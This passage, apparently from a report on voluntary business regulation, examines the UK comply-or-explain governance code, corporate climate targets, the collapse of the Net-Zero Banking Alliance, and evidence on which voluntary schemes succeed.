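Better data could narrow the range. The EPA sent its 33/50 invitations in rounds, starting with the heaviest polluters, so early and late invitees already differed. If it had instead randomly chosen half of a group of similar firms to be invited two years later than the rest, the difference in releases between the two halves over those years would have measured the effect of an invitation. Dividing that difference by the share of invited firms that accepted would have given the effect of joining, provided the invitation had no effect on firms that refused. In Ohio, however, plants cut emissions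 whether or not they accepted the invitation, which suggests that it may have affected those that refused too. Researchers would therefore also need a group of similar plants that the regulator never contacted.

They would need to know what each plant promised, which the EPA didn't publish for 33/50, and how much each plant produced. Plants already report the ratio of this year's production to last year's, and King and Lenox used it in some of their estimates of plant size. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warn that plants may report this ratio inconsistently, so one whose output fell by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

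## Does flexible wording produce thoughtful compliance? The comply-or-explain codes

The three explanations also differ on how firms will use the freedom that a goal-based standard gives them. If managers come to share a code's aims, we would expect them to use it to find arrangements that suit their own company. If they mostly want to look good, we would expect them to pick whatever attracts the fewest questions. The threat explanation gives no firm prediction, because firms would do whatever satisfied legislators.

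Comply-or-explain codes give better evidence of how managers decide what to do than figures on toxic releases, which show only how much a plant released. A listed company must publish its reasons each time it departs from a provision. Britain has more than thirty years of these statements, going back to the Cadbury Committee's 1992 report on company boards.

### How the UK Corporate Governance Code works

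The code's principles are broad, for example that no one person or small group should dominate a board's decisions. Its provisions are more specific, for example that a chair should serve no more than nine years. In *Revised UK Corporate Governance Code and guidance* (2024), the law firm CMS explains that the Listing Rules require companies to apply the principles in a way that shareholders can evaluate. Only the provisions are subject to comply or explain.

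The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which writes the code, reviews a sample of 100 annual reports a year and publishes general comments. It leaves investors to judge a particular company's reasons. Keay (2014), in *Comply or explain in corporate governance codes*, notes that no British regulator assesses companies' statements, and asks whether one should. Shareholders who find an explanation unconvincing can complain to the board, vote against its directors or sell their shares.

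Investors are supposed to enforce the code, but they often have little reason to make the effort because each can free ride on the others. Suppose it would cost an investor £10,000 to study a company's explanation and press for a better chair, and that the new chair would add £500,000 to the company's value. An investor with 1 per cent of the shares would gain only £5,000 and wouldn't bother, although shareholders as a group would gain fifty times the cost.

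### One provision and four responses

Under Provision 9, as reproduced in Euronext's *Irish code v UK code blacklined copy* (2024), the chair should be independent on appointment. A company's own chief executive doesn't qualify. Suppose a retailer's founder has run it for 15 years and now wants to become its chair.

The board can follow the provision by appointing an outsider. It then reports compliance and doesn't have to explain anything further, even if the founder still owns a third of the shares and the outsider never objects to anything.

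A company can also appoint its founder as chair and explain the decision properly. In *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026), the FRC says the board should name the provision it departed from, say why the chair wasn't independent, and explain why it thinks an independent candidate might not do the job as well. The board should describe the risks, such as directors being reluctant to challenge the chair, and what it has done about them. It should also say whether and when it expects to comply. In its *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025), the FRC praises a company that kept an executive chair and described the chair's value to the business and the checks on the chair's power.

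The board can also appoint the founder and give an empty explanation. In real examples quoted in the FRC's guidance, one company said it had "fully explained and justified" the matter when it made the appointment, and another said its chair "continues to lead the Board effectively". Both statements are too generic to help an investor judge whether the founder dominates the board.

Finally, the board can falsely claim full compliance. The FRC has found several companies that claimed full compliance despite clearly departing from the code. This breaks the listing rules, though some cases may have been oversights.

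A good explanation shows that the board thought about the problem, which is what advocates of flexible codes hope for, but even a good one is limited evidence that the board solved it. A reader can check that the chair ran the company for 15 years, but can't tell from an annual report whether the safeguards work.

### What companies did from 1998 to 2004

Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, studied 245 large non-financial companies from the end of 1998 to the middle of 2004, when an earlier edition of the code, called the Combined Code, applied. They checked compliance with eight provisions and sorted the reasons for each departure by whether they contained specific, verifiable facts about the company. They didn't judge whether the reasons made business sense, so they counted good explanations leniently.

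Average compliance with a provision rose from 77 per cent at the start to 91 per cent at the end. The share of companies that departed from at least one provision fell from over 90 per cent to 44 per cent. The largest rises came where the code went further than its predecessor. For example, one provision said that directors' contracts should have notice periods of a year or less. In 1998, 35 per cent of companies followed it, and by 2004 the share was 80 per cent. That is a real change in conduct, because a shorter notice period reduces what a company must pay a director it dismisses. The study had no comparison group of companies outside the code, so it can't show how much of the change the code caused.

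Companies used the freedom to explain much less well. Arcot and colleagues summarise a typical provision roughly like this:

| What the company did | Out of every 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Complied | 90 |
| Departed and gave specific reasons | 2 |
| Departed and gave only general reasons | 6 |
| Departed and gave no reason | 2 |

One provision asked boards to name a senior independent director, so that people could take concerns to someone other than the chair. In 1998 the engineering company BBA said it hadn't yet done so because three new non-executive directors had joined within the past year and the board needed time to settle. In 1999 Reuters said only that it considered such an appointment "unnecessary at present".

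The pattern over time is stronger evidence against the idea that flexibility makes firms think. Most companies repeated the same explanation each year until they switched to full compliance. If boards had kept their arrangements under review, they would sometimes have revised their reasons, or stopped complying when their circumstances changed. Only one company in the sample stopped complying and gave a specific reason that wasn't temporary. Explanations improved on average after 2001, but mainly because companies with poor ones switched to compliance faster than companies with good ones.

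Investors in the supermarket chain Morrison enforced the code only after they had lost money, and then they wanted compliance rather than a better explanation. Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions and in 2004 had no non-executive directors and no audit committee. Shareholders apparently didn't mind while the business did well. Then Morrison bought its rival Safeway and issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, followed by three more. Its shares trailed the market by nearly 40 per cent over the next year. Under pressure from shareholders, the company appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September.

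### Whether good reasons identify good companies

If investors had read the explanations carefully, share prices would already have reflected them. Arcot and colleagues tested this with two hypothetical portfolios. One held companies that either complied fully or gave specific reasons for departing from the code, and the other held companies that departed with general reasons or none. The first returned about 5 per cent more a year. When Arcot and Bruno compared companies of similar size and book value relative to market value, the gap exceeded 12 per cent a year. Companies that departed for specific reasons did about as well as those that complied. *One size does not fit all, after all* (2007), a later paper by the pair, found that companies with genuine reasons for departing outperformed all the others.

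A gap of 12 per cent a year is suspiciously large. The study covers less than six years, including the technology boom and crash. It also doesn't adjust for momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising, which Arcot and colleagues say probably differed between the groups. Companies that gave poor explanations may also have been badly run in ways unrelated to their boards. The results are decent evidence that a well-explained departure isn't a warning sign, but much weaker evidence that flexibility improves performance.

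Arcot and colleagues also proposed a way to decide which provisions should stay flexible. For each provision, they compared the number of departures explained by a specific reason with the number left unexplained. The ratio is a rough measure of how useful the flexibility is, because companies use it well when they depart for a specific reason and badly when they give none. Specific reasons clearly outnumbered missing explanations for the provisions on senior independent directors and audit committees. The reverse was true for two provisions on the number and independence of non-executive directors, and for one on the committee that sets executives' pay. Since 98 and 95 per cent of companies already followed the two provisions on non-executives, a law requiring them would have affected few firms, many of which had given no reason for departing. The ratio treats every departure as equally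 important, but it can be used to make a code strict on one subject and flexible on another.

### Compliance since 2022

The FRC counts how many of the 100 companies in its annual sample disclose at least one departure:

| Year of review | Companies disclosing a departure |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 73 |
| 2023 | 63 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 25 |
| 2026 | 39 |

Most of the fall in 2024 came from one provision, that executives' pension contributions should be aligned with those of the rest of the workforce. According to the FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024*, companies had gradually moved away from contracts that didn't comply. By 2025 only three companies in the sample still departed from the provision. This looks like substantive compliance, since companies had to change actual pension contributions. The provision is also unusually easy to enforce, because an investor only has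 to compare two percentages.

Grant Thornton, an accounting firm, reviews a larger sample drawn only from the 350 biggest listed companies. Its press release, *FTSE 350 Boards Embrace Governance as Compliance Levels Climb*, reports that 69 per cent of 216 companies claimed full compliance in 2025, up from 65 per cent in 2024. About 67 companies departed from the code, and Grant Thornton rated the explanations of about 19 of them (29 per cent) as good or strong. The press release implies that this share fell from 36 per cent a year earlier, while the firm's *Governance is growing but is it growing in the right places* puts it at 29 per cent in both years.

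### Why high compliance may show pressure to conform

If departures fell at random across the code's 41 provisions, companies would have to follow each one about 99 per cent of the time for 69 per cent of companies to follow them all. The FRC (2026) said in March that investors, their advisers and companies themselves had come to regard departures with suspicion. As a result, companies declare full compliance even where another arrangement would serve their shareholders better, and their reports reveal little about how they are run. The FRC doubts another possible explanation for the high rate of compliance, that the provisions suit nearly every company because the boards of large listed companies have similar jobs.

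The response to the new Provision 29, which concerns boards' responsibility for internal controls, fits this account. The provision applies to financial years starting in 2026 or later, and companies are as free to depart from it as from any other. But 92 of the 100 companies in the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) reported that they were preparing for it, while Grant Thornton found that only 1 per cent had made the necessary disclosures early. Companies seem to treat a new provision much as they would a law with a start date, though they may also have thought the provision was a good idea and needed time to prepare.

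Companies don't conform like this everywhere. Keay cites a study in which only 15 per cent of the 130 largest German companies complied fully with Germany's code. This shows that large companies can manage while openly departing from a code. The two countries' figures don't measure how much pressure companies face in each, because the codes differ in content.

Many of the departures that remain in Britain are temporary. In 2025 nine companies departed from the provision on audit committees, mostly because directors had left and the board hadn't yet replaced them. The FRC's model explanation, from Rolls-Royce, also concerns a temporary departure. The code asks that the chair of a remuneration committee have already served on one for a year. When the incumbent left at the end of 2019, Rolls-Royce promoted a director who had served for five months and described that director's experience in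 detail. Arcot and colleagues point out that a binding rule with a grace period could also allow temporary departures. A flexible code is clearly better only for companies that want a permanently different arrangement and can defend it, and those seem to be rare.

The FRC has tried to change investors' attitudes by advising them. In the 2021 edition of *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting*, it told companies and shareholders not to favour strict compliance over effective governance, and it was still making the same point five years later.

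The rise to 39 departures in 2026 may mean that companies have become more willing to depart. If both years' samples were random, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in thirty. But 2026 was also the first year of reporting under a new edition of the code, and the first in which the FRC assessed small companies separately, which departed slightly more often. The FRC's latest guidance can't explain much of the rise, because it came out in March, when many companies had nearly finished their reports. The review found that some companies explained their departures clearly, but the quality of explanations was still inconsistent.

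### Replacing the rule with "apply and explain"

Guy Jubb, a former head of governance at the fund manager Standard Life Investments, used to support comply or explain but now thinks it has passed its "sell-by date". In *From principles to prosperity*, an article for the Institute of Directors, Jubb blames a change in who owns British companies. Between 1990 and 2020, the share of these companies held by British insurers and pension funds fell from 52 per cent to just over 4 per cent. Many of the new owners are index funds, which hold thousands of companies and have few staff to talk to each one. Many investors follow the recommendations of proxy agencies, firms that advise shareholders how to vote. Boards therefore have little incentive to depart from a provision, because doing so risks a dispute with people who may not have read their reasons.

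Jubb wants every company to explain how it applies the principles, instead of reporting whether it follows the provisions. A declaration of compliance would no longer be enough, and auditors could check that boards' explanations were fair. Large private companies already use a similar system, the Wates Principles, which the FRC published in 2018. According to Mondaq's *Corporate governance FRC review of corporate governance reporting by large private companies*, these companies' reports are generally strong on risk management and stakeholder relations, but weaker on purpose, pay and the make-up of the board.

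Listed companies already have to apply and explain the code's principles, though, and the results are not encouraging. One principle is that directors should promote the company's desired culture. In its 2025 review, the FRC found that most companies did not say what their directors had done to promote it. The FRC also complained about stock phrases such as "People are central to our success."

The change would also make departures harder to spot. At present, an investor with 2,000 holdings can look for the companies that report that their chair isn't independent, and read only those explanations. Under Jubb's proposal, the investor would have 2,000 explanations to read and no quick way to find the unusual ones. If the problem is that investors don't read enough, longer reports from every company seem unlikely to solve it. A compromise would be to keep the provisions, so that departures remain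 easy to find, and have auditors check the reasons for them.

### The UK Stewardship Code

Britain has a second voluntary code, the UK Stewardship Code, meant to make investors better at this job. The FRC launched it in 2010 for fund managers, pension funds and the firms that advise them. Signatories published a statement of how they monitored companies, when they would intervene and how they voted.

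By 2016 the FRC had nearly 300 signatories and doubted the quality of many of their statements, so it graded them. More than 120 signatories reached the top tier. Fund managers in the bottom tier had about six months to improve or be removed from the list. Some improved and others left, and the FRC abolished the bottom tier in 2017. Grading got weak signatories to act, which fits the club theorists' view that a scheme needs sanctions. But the FRC was grading what investors wrote, so a fund manager could reach the top tier by describing its policy clearly, however it voted.

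Sir John Kingman made that criticism in his December 2018 review of the FRC for the government. He called the code "not effective in practice" and wanted it to focus on outcomes instead of policy statements. He thought the government should seriously consider abolishing the code if it continued to produce boilerplate.

The FRC's 2020 Stewardship Code required signatories to apply and explain its principles and to report each year on their actions and the results. The FRC also became stricter about admission, and in 2021 it turned down about a third of the first 189 applicants. This screening was a better defence against adverse selection than Responsible Care ever had, though the FRC still judged applicants by their own reports.

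A further revision took effect in 2026. By July the FRC had accepted 191 organisations as signatories (Umesh 2026, *FRC publishes latest UK Stewardship Code signatories list*). In November the FRC (2026) found that about 70 per cent of signatories' reports were shorter than the year before, and the average report was a fifth shorter. The FRC praised the signatories' case studies of talks with companies. Because signatories choose which cases to include, the case studies can show that an investor sometimes presses a board, but not how often.

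The FRC wanted signatories to pay more attention to how they oversee the outside managers and advisers they hire. This oversight matters for comply or explain because many pension funds hire a manager to vote their shares, and that manager may follow a proxy agency's recommendation. When a company's founder stands for election as chair, the vote may depend on an analyst at that agency, who has hundreds of other companies to cover in the same few weeks and may not have time to weigh the board's explanation.

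## Do pledges last when they become costly? Climate targets and bank alliances

The three explanations also lead to different predictions about how long a pledge will last. If managers share the pledge's aim, or customers reward firms for keeping it, firms should keep it even when that becomes fairly expensive. If firms make pledges to avoid a law, they should lose interest in them once the law looks unlikely. If firms make pledges to look good, they should drop them as quietly as they can when keeping them starts to cost money. Climate pledges are a good test because firms usually make them years before they have to deliver.

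### The targets that fell due in 2020

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) traced 1,041 firms that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. It used firms' answers to a yearly survey by CDP, a non-profit that collects companies' climate data, and included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a firm's own emissions or those from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24 per cent.

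| Outcome | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Missed it | 88 | 8.5% |
| Stopped reporting on it before the outcome was due | 320 | 30.7% |

Firms in the last row still answered the survey but no longer mentioned the target. Finnair, for example, announced in 2017 that it would cut the carbon intensity of its business by about 17 per cent by 2020. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the airline's financial statements for 2020 didn't mention that target but contained two new ones, for 2025 and 2045.

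Some firms may have dropped a target because they were about to miss it. Where a target covered total emissions, Jiang and colleagues could calculate the result from the firm's published emissions. They found that 63 per cent of these disappeared targets would have been missed. If that share held for all 320 firms whose targets disappeared, about 28 per cent of the sample missed their targets, more than three times the share that reported doing so. The pandemic doesn't explain the disappearances, since only 15 per cent of these firms stopped reporting in 2020.

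The failures drew little attention. The press covered only three of the 88, and all three firms had admitted the failure in their sustainability reports. The researchers found reports for 78 of the firms that missed their targets, and only 26 of those firms acknowledged the failure. Share prices didn't move significantly when the results came out, and environmental ratings didn't fall significantly. Yet ratings had risen when firms announced the targets, so a firm could benefit from announcing a target without being penalized for missing it.

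In the days around the articles, shares in two of the three firms in the news did fall relative to what the market would predict, Kraft Heinz's by 5.8 per cent and FedEx's by 4.2 per cent. Two share prices over two weeks are weak evidence, but if the publicity caused the falls, investors punished firms that had been honest and not those that kept quiet.

Surprisingly, firms in countries that required environmental disclosure met their targets less often than firms elsewhere (57 per cent against 71 per cent), mostly because more of their targets disappeared. Firms under scrutiny may have preferred to drop a target rather than be seen to miss it. Or firms elsewhere may have claimed successes that nobody checked, in which case the overall figure of 61 per cent is also too high.

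The best defence of these firms is that a missed target may still have lowered emissions. A firm that promises a 40 per cent cut and achieves 30 has done more than one that promises 10 and achieves 12. Jiang and colleagues found no significant difference in emissions cuts between firms whose targets disappeared and firms that met theirs, and some of the disappeared targets had been replaced with more ambitious ones with later dates. The defence is weaker for the 88 firms that reported failure, because they cut less than the successful firms and their targets had been no more ambitious. The study also doesn't show that any of the targets caused cuts, because it didn't compare these firms with similar ones that had no target.

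Companies can submit their climate targets to the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which assesses whether the planned cuts are consistent with international climate goals. By the end of 2022, SBTi had approved the targets of 1,859 companies. In March 2024, it publicly marked the net-zero commitments of more than 200 companies, including Microsoft and Unilever, as removed because they had missed its deadline for submitting targets. Publishing these removals makes it harder for companies to drop a promise quietly, but only at the target-setting stage. The NewClimate Institute, a think tank, complains that the system still rewards ambition over action and does little to check whether companies meet their targets.

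Whether firms keep their climate targets matters more as targets become common. Jones (2026) reports in *Emission Impossible* that 84 per cent of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, and judges that many of these targets are at risk. Jiang and colleagues also found that firms which set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records, as one would expect if poor performers had learned that they could miss a target without consequences.

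### What the banks promised

A public alliance with common rules ought to make a pledge harder to drop. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, convened by the United Nations and led by member banks, began in April 2021 with 43 banks. By October 2024 it had 144, which held 41 per cent of the world's banking assets, according to IEEFA, an energy research institute.

A bank's chief executive signed the commitment, which covered the bank's financed emissions, meaning the greenhouse gases released by the businesses it lends to and invests in. According to UNEP FI, the UN body that hosted the alliance, a bank had to align these emissions with a path to net zero by 2050. It had 18 months to set its first targets for 2030 and 36 months to set targets for further sectors, and it had to publish its progress every year. The bank chose its own targets and how to meet them.

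The penalties for failing to set a target were mild. A bank that set no valid target on time could ask for an extension, normally of up to a year, and the alliance could then list it as "inactive" for six months before removing it from the members' web page. Under UNEP FI's timetable, a bank could be a member for three years without a valid target. The procedure had no penalty for missing a target once it was set.

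### Whether the promise changed lending

*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) tests whether joining the alliance changed what banks did. It uses the European Central Bank's register of nearly all business loans in the euro area, which records the lender, borrower, amount and interest rate. Of the 331 banking groups in the register, 34 had joined the alliance. Members had average assets of €446 billion, against €30 billion for other banks, and in 2018 they had lent a larger share of their money to mining, which includes coal, oil and gas.

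The study combined three comparisons of lending from 2018 to 2023: before and after a bank joined, between members and non-members, and between the sectors a member had targeted and other sectors. The strictest version looked at firms that borrowed from more than one bank. Suppose a steelmaker owes €10 million each to a member and a non-member. If both loans shrink to €9 million, the steelmaker probably needed less money, but if only the member's loan shrinks, the pledge is a likelier cause.

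| What the pledge might have changed | Estimated effect of joining | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lending to targeted sectors | 1.2% higher | 2.7% lower to 5.1% higher |
| Interest rates for targeted sectors | 0.02 points lower | 0.08 points lower to 0.05 points higher |
| Emissions of firms that borrow mainly from members | 1.5% lower | 7% lower to 5% higher |

Members also became about 3 percentage points more likely than other banks to take on new borrowers in the sectors they had targeted. They didn't significantly increase their lending for renewable power projects. Worldwide, the data rule out a cut of more than 4 per cent in their lending to mining.

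Sastry and colleagues conclude that their estimates exclude even moderate effects. This conclusion is fair for lending but less so for emissions. The emissions estimate comes from 844 firms in the European carbon market, and its range includes a 7 per cent cut, which would be a good result by the standards of the voluntary programmes that Morgenstern and Pizer compared.

The alliance's members were taking on more borrowers in these sectors, whereas a bank that was serious about a 2030 target would presumably have changed some of its new lending within two years. This weakens the argument that the test came too early, although ten of the 34 banks had yet to set a sector target by September 2023 and the first targets were for 2030. A bank that lends a steelmaker the money for a cleaner furnace may also see its financed emissions rise for a while.

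Other research on banks is mixed. Sastry and colleagues cite an earlier version of *Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel* (Kacperczyk and Peydró, 2024) as evidence that some lenders did withdraw from firms with high reported emissions. Results in this field depend heavily on how researchers define a polluting firm and a green bank. *Business as Usual* has the advantage of using the sectors the banks chose themselves.

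Members' overall ratings for environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance rose by more than half a notch after the alliance began (one notch is the step from AA to AAA). This comparison had no control group, so ratings may have been rising at other banks too.

### The Principles for Responsible Investment

Investors provide a second test of whether signing a pledge changes where money goes. The Principles for Responsible Investment commit signatories to consider environmental and social matters, and those signatories managed over $120 trillion by the end of 2021. Since 2014 they have had to complete a yearly survey about their methods (Ceccarelli, Glossner and Homanen, 2022), but they choose their own investments.

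*Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (2022) matched investors' shareholdings with ESG ratings from three agencies. Outside the United States, signatories held better-rated companies than non-signatories did. American signatories did no better than non-signatories, and those that had joined late, had recently performed badly or served retail clients did worse. The ratings of the companies they bought didn't improve afterwards either.

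The American results look like adverse selection, with investors signing to attract clients. The better results elsewhere may only be a selection effect, if signatories held highly rated companies before they signed. ESG ratings are also a weak measure of conduct. Jiang and colleagues found that a company's rating rises when it announces a target but does not change when it misses one, so a signatory could improve its score by buying companies that announce targets, whether or not they meet them.

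### How the alliance ended

In 2022 some American banks, among the banking alliance's largest members, threatened to leave over strict rules on fossil fuels from Race to Zero, the UN campaign that accredited the alliance's pledges. The alliance dropped those requirements, which annoyed Triodos, a Dutch bank that specialises in sustainable lending. It then became stricter for a time. In March 2024 members voted to extend their targets to the emissions of companies whose shares and bonds they help to sell (UNEP FI, 2024).

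A month later Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told shareholders that the bank would use the word "commitment" "much more reservedly in the future". Goldman Sachs left the alliance in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. By 7 January JPMorgan and the other four of the six largest American banks had also left, and only three small American members remained (Rives 2025, *With JPMorgan gone, all major US banks have now left*). The biggest Canadian banks followed. ABN AMRO's *What does the NZBA exodus tell us about banks' climate ambitions?* calculates that these departures cut the members' total assets by 22 per cent.

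The remaining members loosened the rules in April 2025:

| | 2024 guidelines | 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on global warming | 1.5°C | "Well below" 2°C, striving for 1.5°C |
| Setting targets | Mandatory | Recommended |
| A bank that departs from the rules | Must explain why | No general duty to explain |
| Shares and bonds sold for clients | In targets from November 2025 | Recommended |

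The Net-Zero Banking Alliance's *Guidance for Climate Target Setting for Banks* (2025) added that members were not responsible for outcomes that depended on factors outside their control, and that a "science-based" target didn't need outside validation. In July 2025, by contrast, the SBTi published a final net-zero standard that required financial institutions to adopt a policy on moving away from fossil fuels, according to Sierra Club's *Corporate Climate Group SBTi Published Final Standards for Financial Institutions* (2025). Even before then, only three of the 34 alliance members in the euro-area study had had their targets validated by the SBTi.

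The alliance's chair hoped the looser guidance would attract more banks, but members left instead. Triodos left on the day of the vote and called the new text "watered down" (Global Trade Review, *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals*). HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer. In August the alliance paused its work and asked members whether to replace membership with published guidance. They agreed, and the alliance shut down on 3 October 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025).

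### Why the banks left

The timing suggests a political motive. All six big American banks left within about two months of the election, after more than three years as members. None of them cited the political backlash, according to BusinessWorld's *Exodus by big Wall Street banks from top climate group worries advocates*, but a bank would have had little to gain by doing so.

Antitrust law is a narrower explanation. Competitors who agree to deny credit to an industry may be breaking the law, and some American lawmakers alleged that membership of the alliance was a violation. The 2025 guidance seems to address that charge, since it emphasizes that banks set every target "independently and individually". But the banks had faced legal risk since at least 2022, when nineteen Republican state attorneys-general opened an investigation into them, according to a Climate Home article republished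 by Changemakr Asia, and they stayed in the alliance for two more years. In December 2024 the law was much the same, but the federal government was about to change hands, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

The banks' handling of their own targets is more informative, because a bank that sets a target alone can't be conspiring with anyone. If the banks had mainly wanted to escape the cost of cutting financed emissions, they would have dropped those targets too. Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* reports that Wells Fargo dropped its targets, while the other five banks initially kept theirs. That suggests that for most of them the problem was membership in the group. It is weaker evidence that they meant to meet the targets, since a 2030 target cost little to keep in early 2025.

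Share prices give some evidence that investors once expected membership to be expensive. Yildirim and Vanwalleghem (2026), in *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, found that founding members' shares fell by an average of 2 per cent when they joined. They infer that investors believed the promise and expected it to reduce profits. But the founders all joined on the day of the launch, so other news about banks that day could have contributed. Neither later signings nor exits had a significant effect on share prices. If investors had still expected membership to restrict lending, share prices should have risen when banks left.

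Members had hardly changed their lending, so current costs don't explain much. Future costs may have mattered more, with the 2030 deadline approaching and the rule on shares and bonds due to take effect in November 2025. Political pressure, mainly through antitrust claims, is still the best explanation for the American exits. This fits the threat explanation in an unusual way, because the threat encouraged banks to leave. In 2021 a bank could join to get ahead of climate regulation, but by the end of 2024 an American bank had more to fear from politicians who objected to its membership.

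### Joint pledges and separate ones

Hartanto and colleagues studied 102 listed banks and found no significant average change in the share prices of those that left the alliance between December 2024 and August 2025. American banks that left tended to do better than others. On several exit dates, the remaining members' shares fell, which suggests investors thought staying would cost banks more than leaving once the alliance had begun to lose credibility.

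An invented example shows how a few exits can bring down a group. Ten banks value membership at 7, 8, 9 and so on up to 16. Hostile politicians impose a burden of 60 on the group, which the members share equally. Each bears 6, which is less than membership is worth to any of them, so all ten stay. Then the two banks that value membership most leave for unrelated reasons.

| Banks still in | Cost to each | Who leaves next |
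|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.5 | The bank that values membership at 7 |
| 7 | 8.6 | The bank that values it at 8 |
| 6 | 10 | The bank that values it at 9 |
| 5 | 12 | The banks that value it at 10 and 11 |
| 3 | 20 | All three |

All eight would have stayed if the first two had stayed. This result depends on the pressure staying constant as the group shrinks, and American politicians may have cared less about the alliance once the American banks had left. But many of the remaining large banks also do business in the United States. A similar alliance of asset managers suspended its activities in January 2025, shortly after BlackRock, its largest member, left (ESG Dive, 2025).

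Separate pledges don't have this weakness, because one bank's retreat doesn't raise another's costs. After the alliance closed, several Southeast Asian banks told Eco-Business that they would keep their own goals (*As NZBA shuts down membership model, Southeast Asian banks reaffirm decarbonisation efforts*). But separate pledges are much easier to abandon without anyone noticing. Newspapers around the world reported the exits from the alliance, whereas the press reported only three of the 88 failed targets for 2020. Anyone who wants to know in 2030 whether a former member has met its target will probably have to look in that bank's own reports. Of the firms that missed their 2020 targets and whose reports Jiang and colleagues found, only a third had admitted the failure in those reports.

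## Which conditions separate the schemes that work

The banking alliance lasted four and a half years, while the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has kept every American nuclear utility as a member since 1979. The two schemes differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which differences mattered. A survey of many schemes might show this, if the better ones share features that the worse ones lack. The RSPB's review of 161 schemes was the largest of its kind when it came out in 2015.

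### The survey of 161 schemes

For their review, McCarthy and Morling searched the web for phrases such as "voluntary agreement" and gathered what they could find on each scheme, from academic papers to press releases. About two thirds of the schemes concerned the environment, and 58 per cent came from the European Union.

Each measure had fixed cut-offs for scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. A scheme that met no more than half its targets scored 0 for achievement, one that met up to three quarters scored 0.5, and one that met more scored 1. The same cut-offs applied to uptake, measured by members' share of the problem where possible. A scheme scored 0 for ambition if its targets went no further than business as usual or were too weak to meet the public goal.

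| Measure | Schemes with enough information to score | Share of those that scored 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement of targets | 91% | 64% |
| Ambition | 30% | 78% |
| Uptake | 52% | 57% |

The review found that 82 per cent of schemes had at least one low score. The true share is probably higher, because most schemes had scores for only one or two of the three measures and so had fewer chances to score low. Of the about 26 schemes with all three scores, all but one scored 0 on at least one measure.

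McCarthy and Morling found evidence that about 63 of the schemes were backed by a credible threat of law or by a supporting policy, such as a tax or an existing regulation. Of these, 34 per cent did at least moderately well on every measure on which they were scored, compared with 8 per cent of the others. Schemes backed only by a threat did about as well as those backed by a law or tax, with average scores of 0.40 and 0.41 out of 1. The remaining schemes averaged 0.17.

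This fits the threat explanation, but the comparison is weak because the remaining schemes include some that had no threat and others for which McCarthy and Morling found no information. If people write more about successful schemes, those schemes will more often have a documented threat, even if threats have no effect. McCarthy and Morling call the result indicative only. They also counted a target as met regardless of why it was met, and sometimes had to rely on an industry's own account.

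The RSPB also has a stake in the answer, because it campaigns for environmental law and uses the review to attack the British government's policy of regulating only as a last resort. Three academics reviewed a draft, and the review lists every scheme's scores for readers to check. But someone with the opposite views would presumably have set some of the cut-offs differently.

In their review, McCarthy and Morling recommend that voluntary schemes have measurable targets, public reporting, independent checks and penalties. They took these recommendations from earlier research and didn't test whether schemes with those features scored better, so the evidence for each feature has to come from elsewhere.

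### Responsible Care after certification

Responsible Care is a useful case for studying the effect of independent checks, because it ran for over a decade without compulsory ones and then introduced them. In a draft of their paper on the change, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that government rules covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988. By then, companies had begun to distance themselves from a code that no longer set them apart.

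The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded by requiring every member to have its management system certified by an accredited outside auditor. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits, which covered headquarters and plants. Members must renew the certificate every three years.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) followed 821 chemical plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in emissions after 2005 at members' plants with the change at other plants, correcting for firms' choice to join. On average, certification had no discernible effect. According to an earlier draft, emissions were falling at both groups of plants, and members' emissions did not start to fall faster relative to other plants' once certification began.

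Li and colleagues studied 1,136 plants over the same years and also found no significant effect on accidents. Accidents are rare, so their study could have missed a moderate improvement. Both studies could also understate a delayed effect, because some members weren't certified until 2007.

Andrew King, who had criticised Responsible Care in earlier work with Lenox, argued in an article for the Tuck School of Business that its reforms seemed to be working. King wrote that effective schemes need penalties, impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules. But the research King cites on members' management systems came out in 2005, when certification was only beginning, so it can't show what certification achieved, and the later studies are better evidence.

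The most likely reason for the disappointing result is that auditors check whether a company has a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but don't hold it to any level of emissions. Companies also had little obvious reason to fear a bad audit, since the association had no record of expelling members.

Research on ISO 14001, the model for Responsible Care's certification, is mixed. Vidovic and colleagues cite two studies. Toffel (2006) found that certified plants cut pollution more than others. King and others (2005) found that certification showed a plant was making an effort but wasn't associated with lower emissions.

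The programme has continued to grow. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2025* (2025) reports that outside auditors cover nearly 1,200 plants, and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. The report doesn't compare members with non-members, so it doesn't show how much of the cut members would have made without the programme.

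### The audit trial in Gujarat

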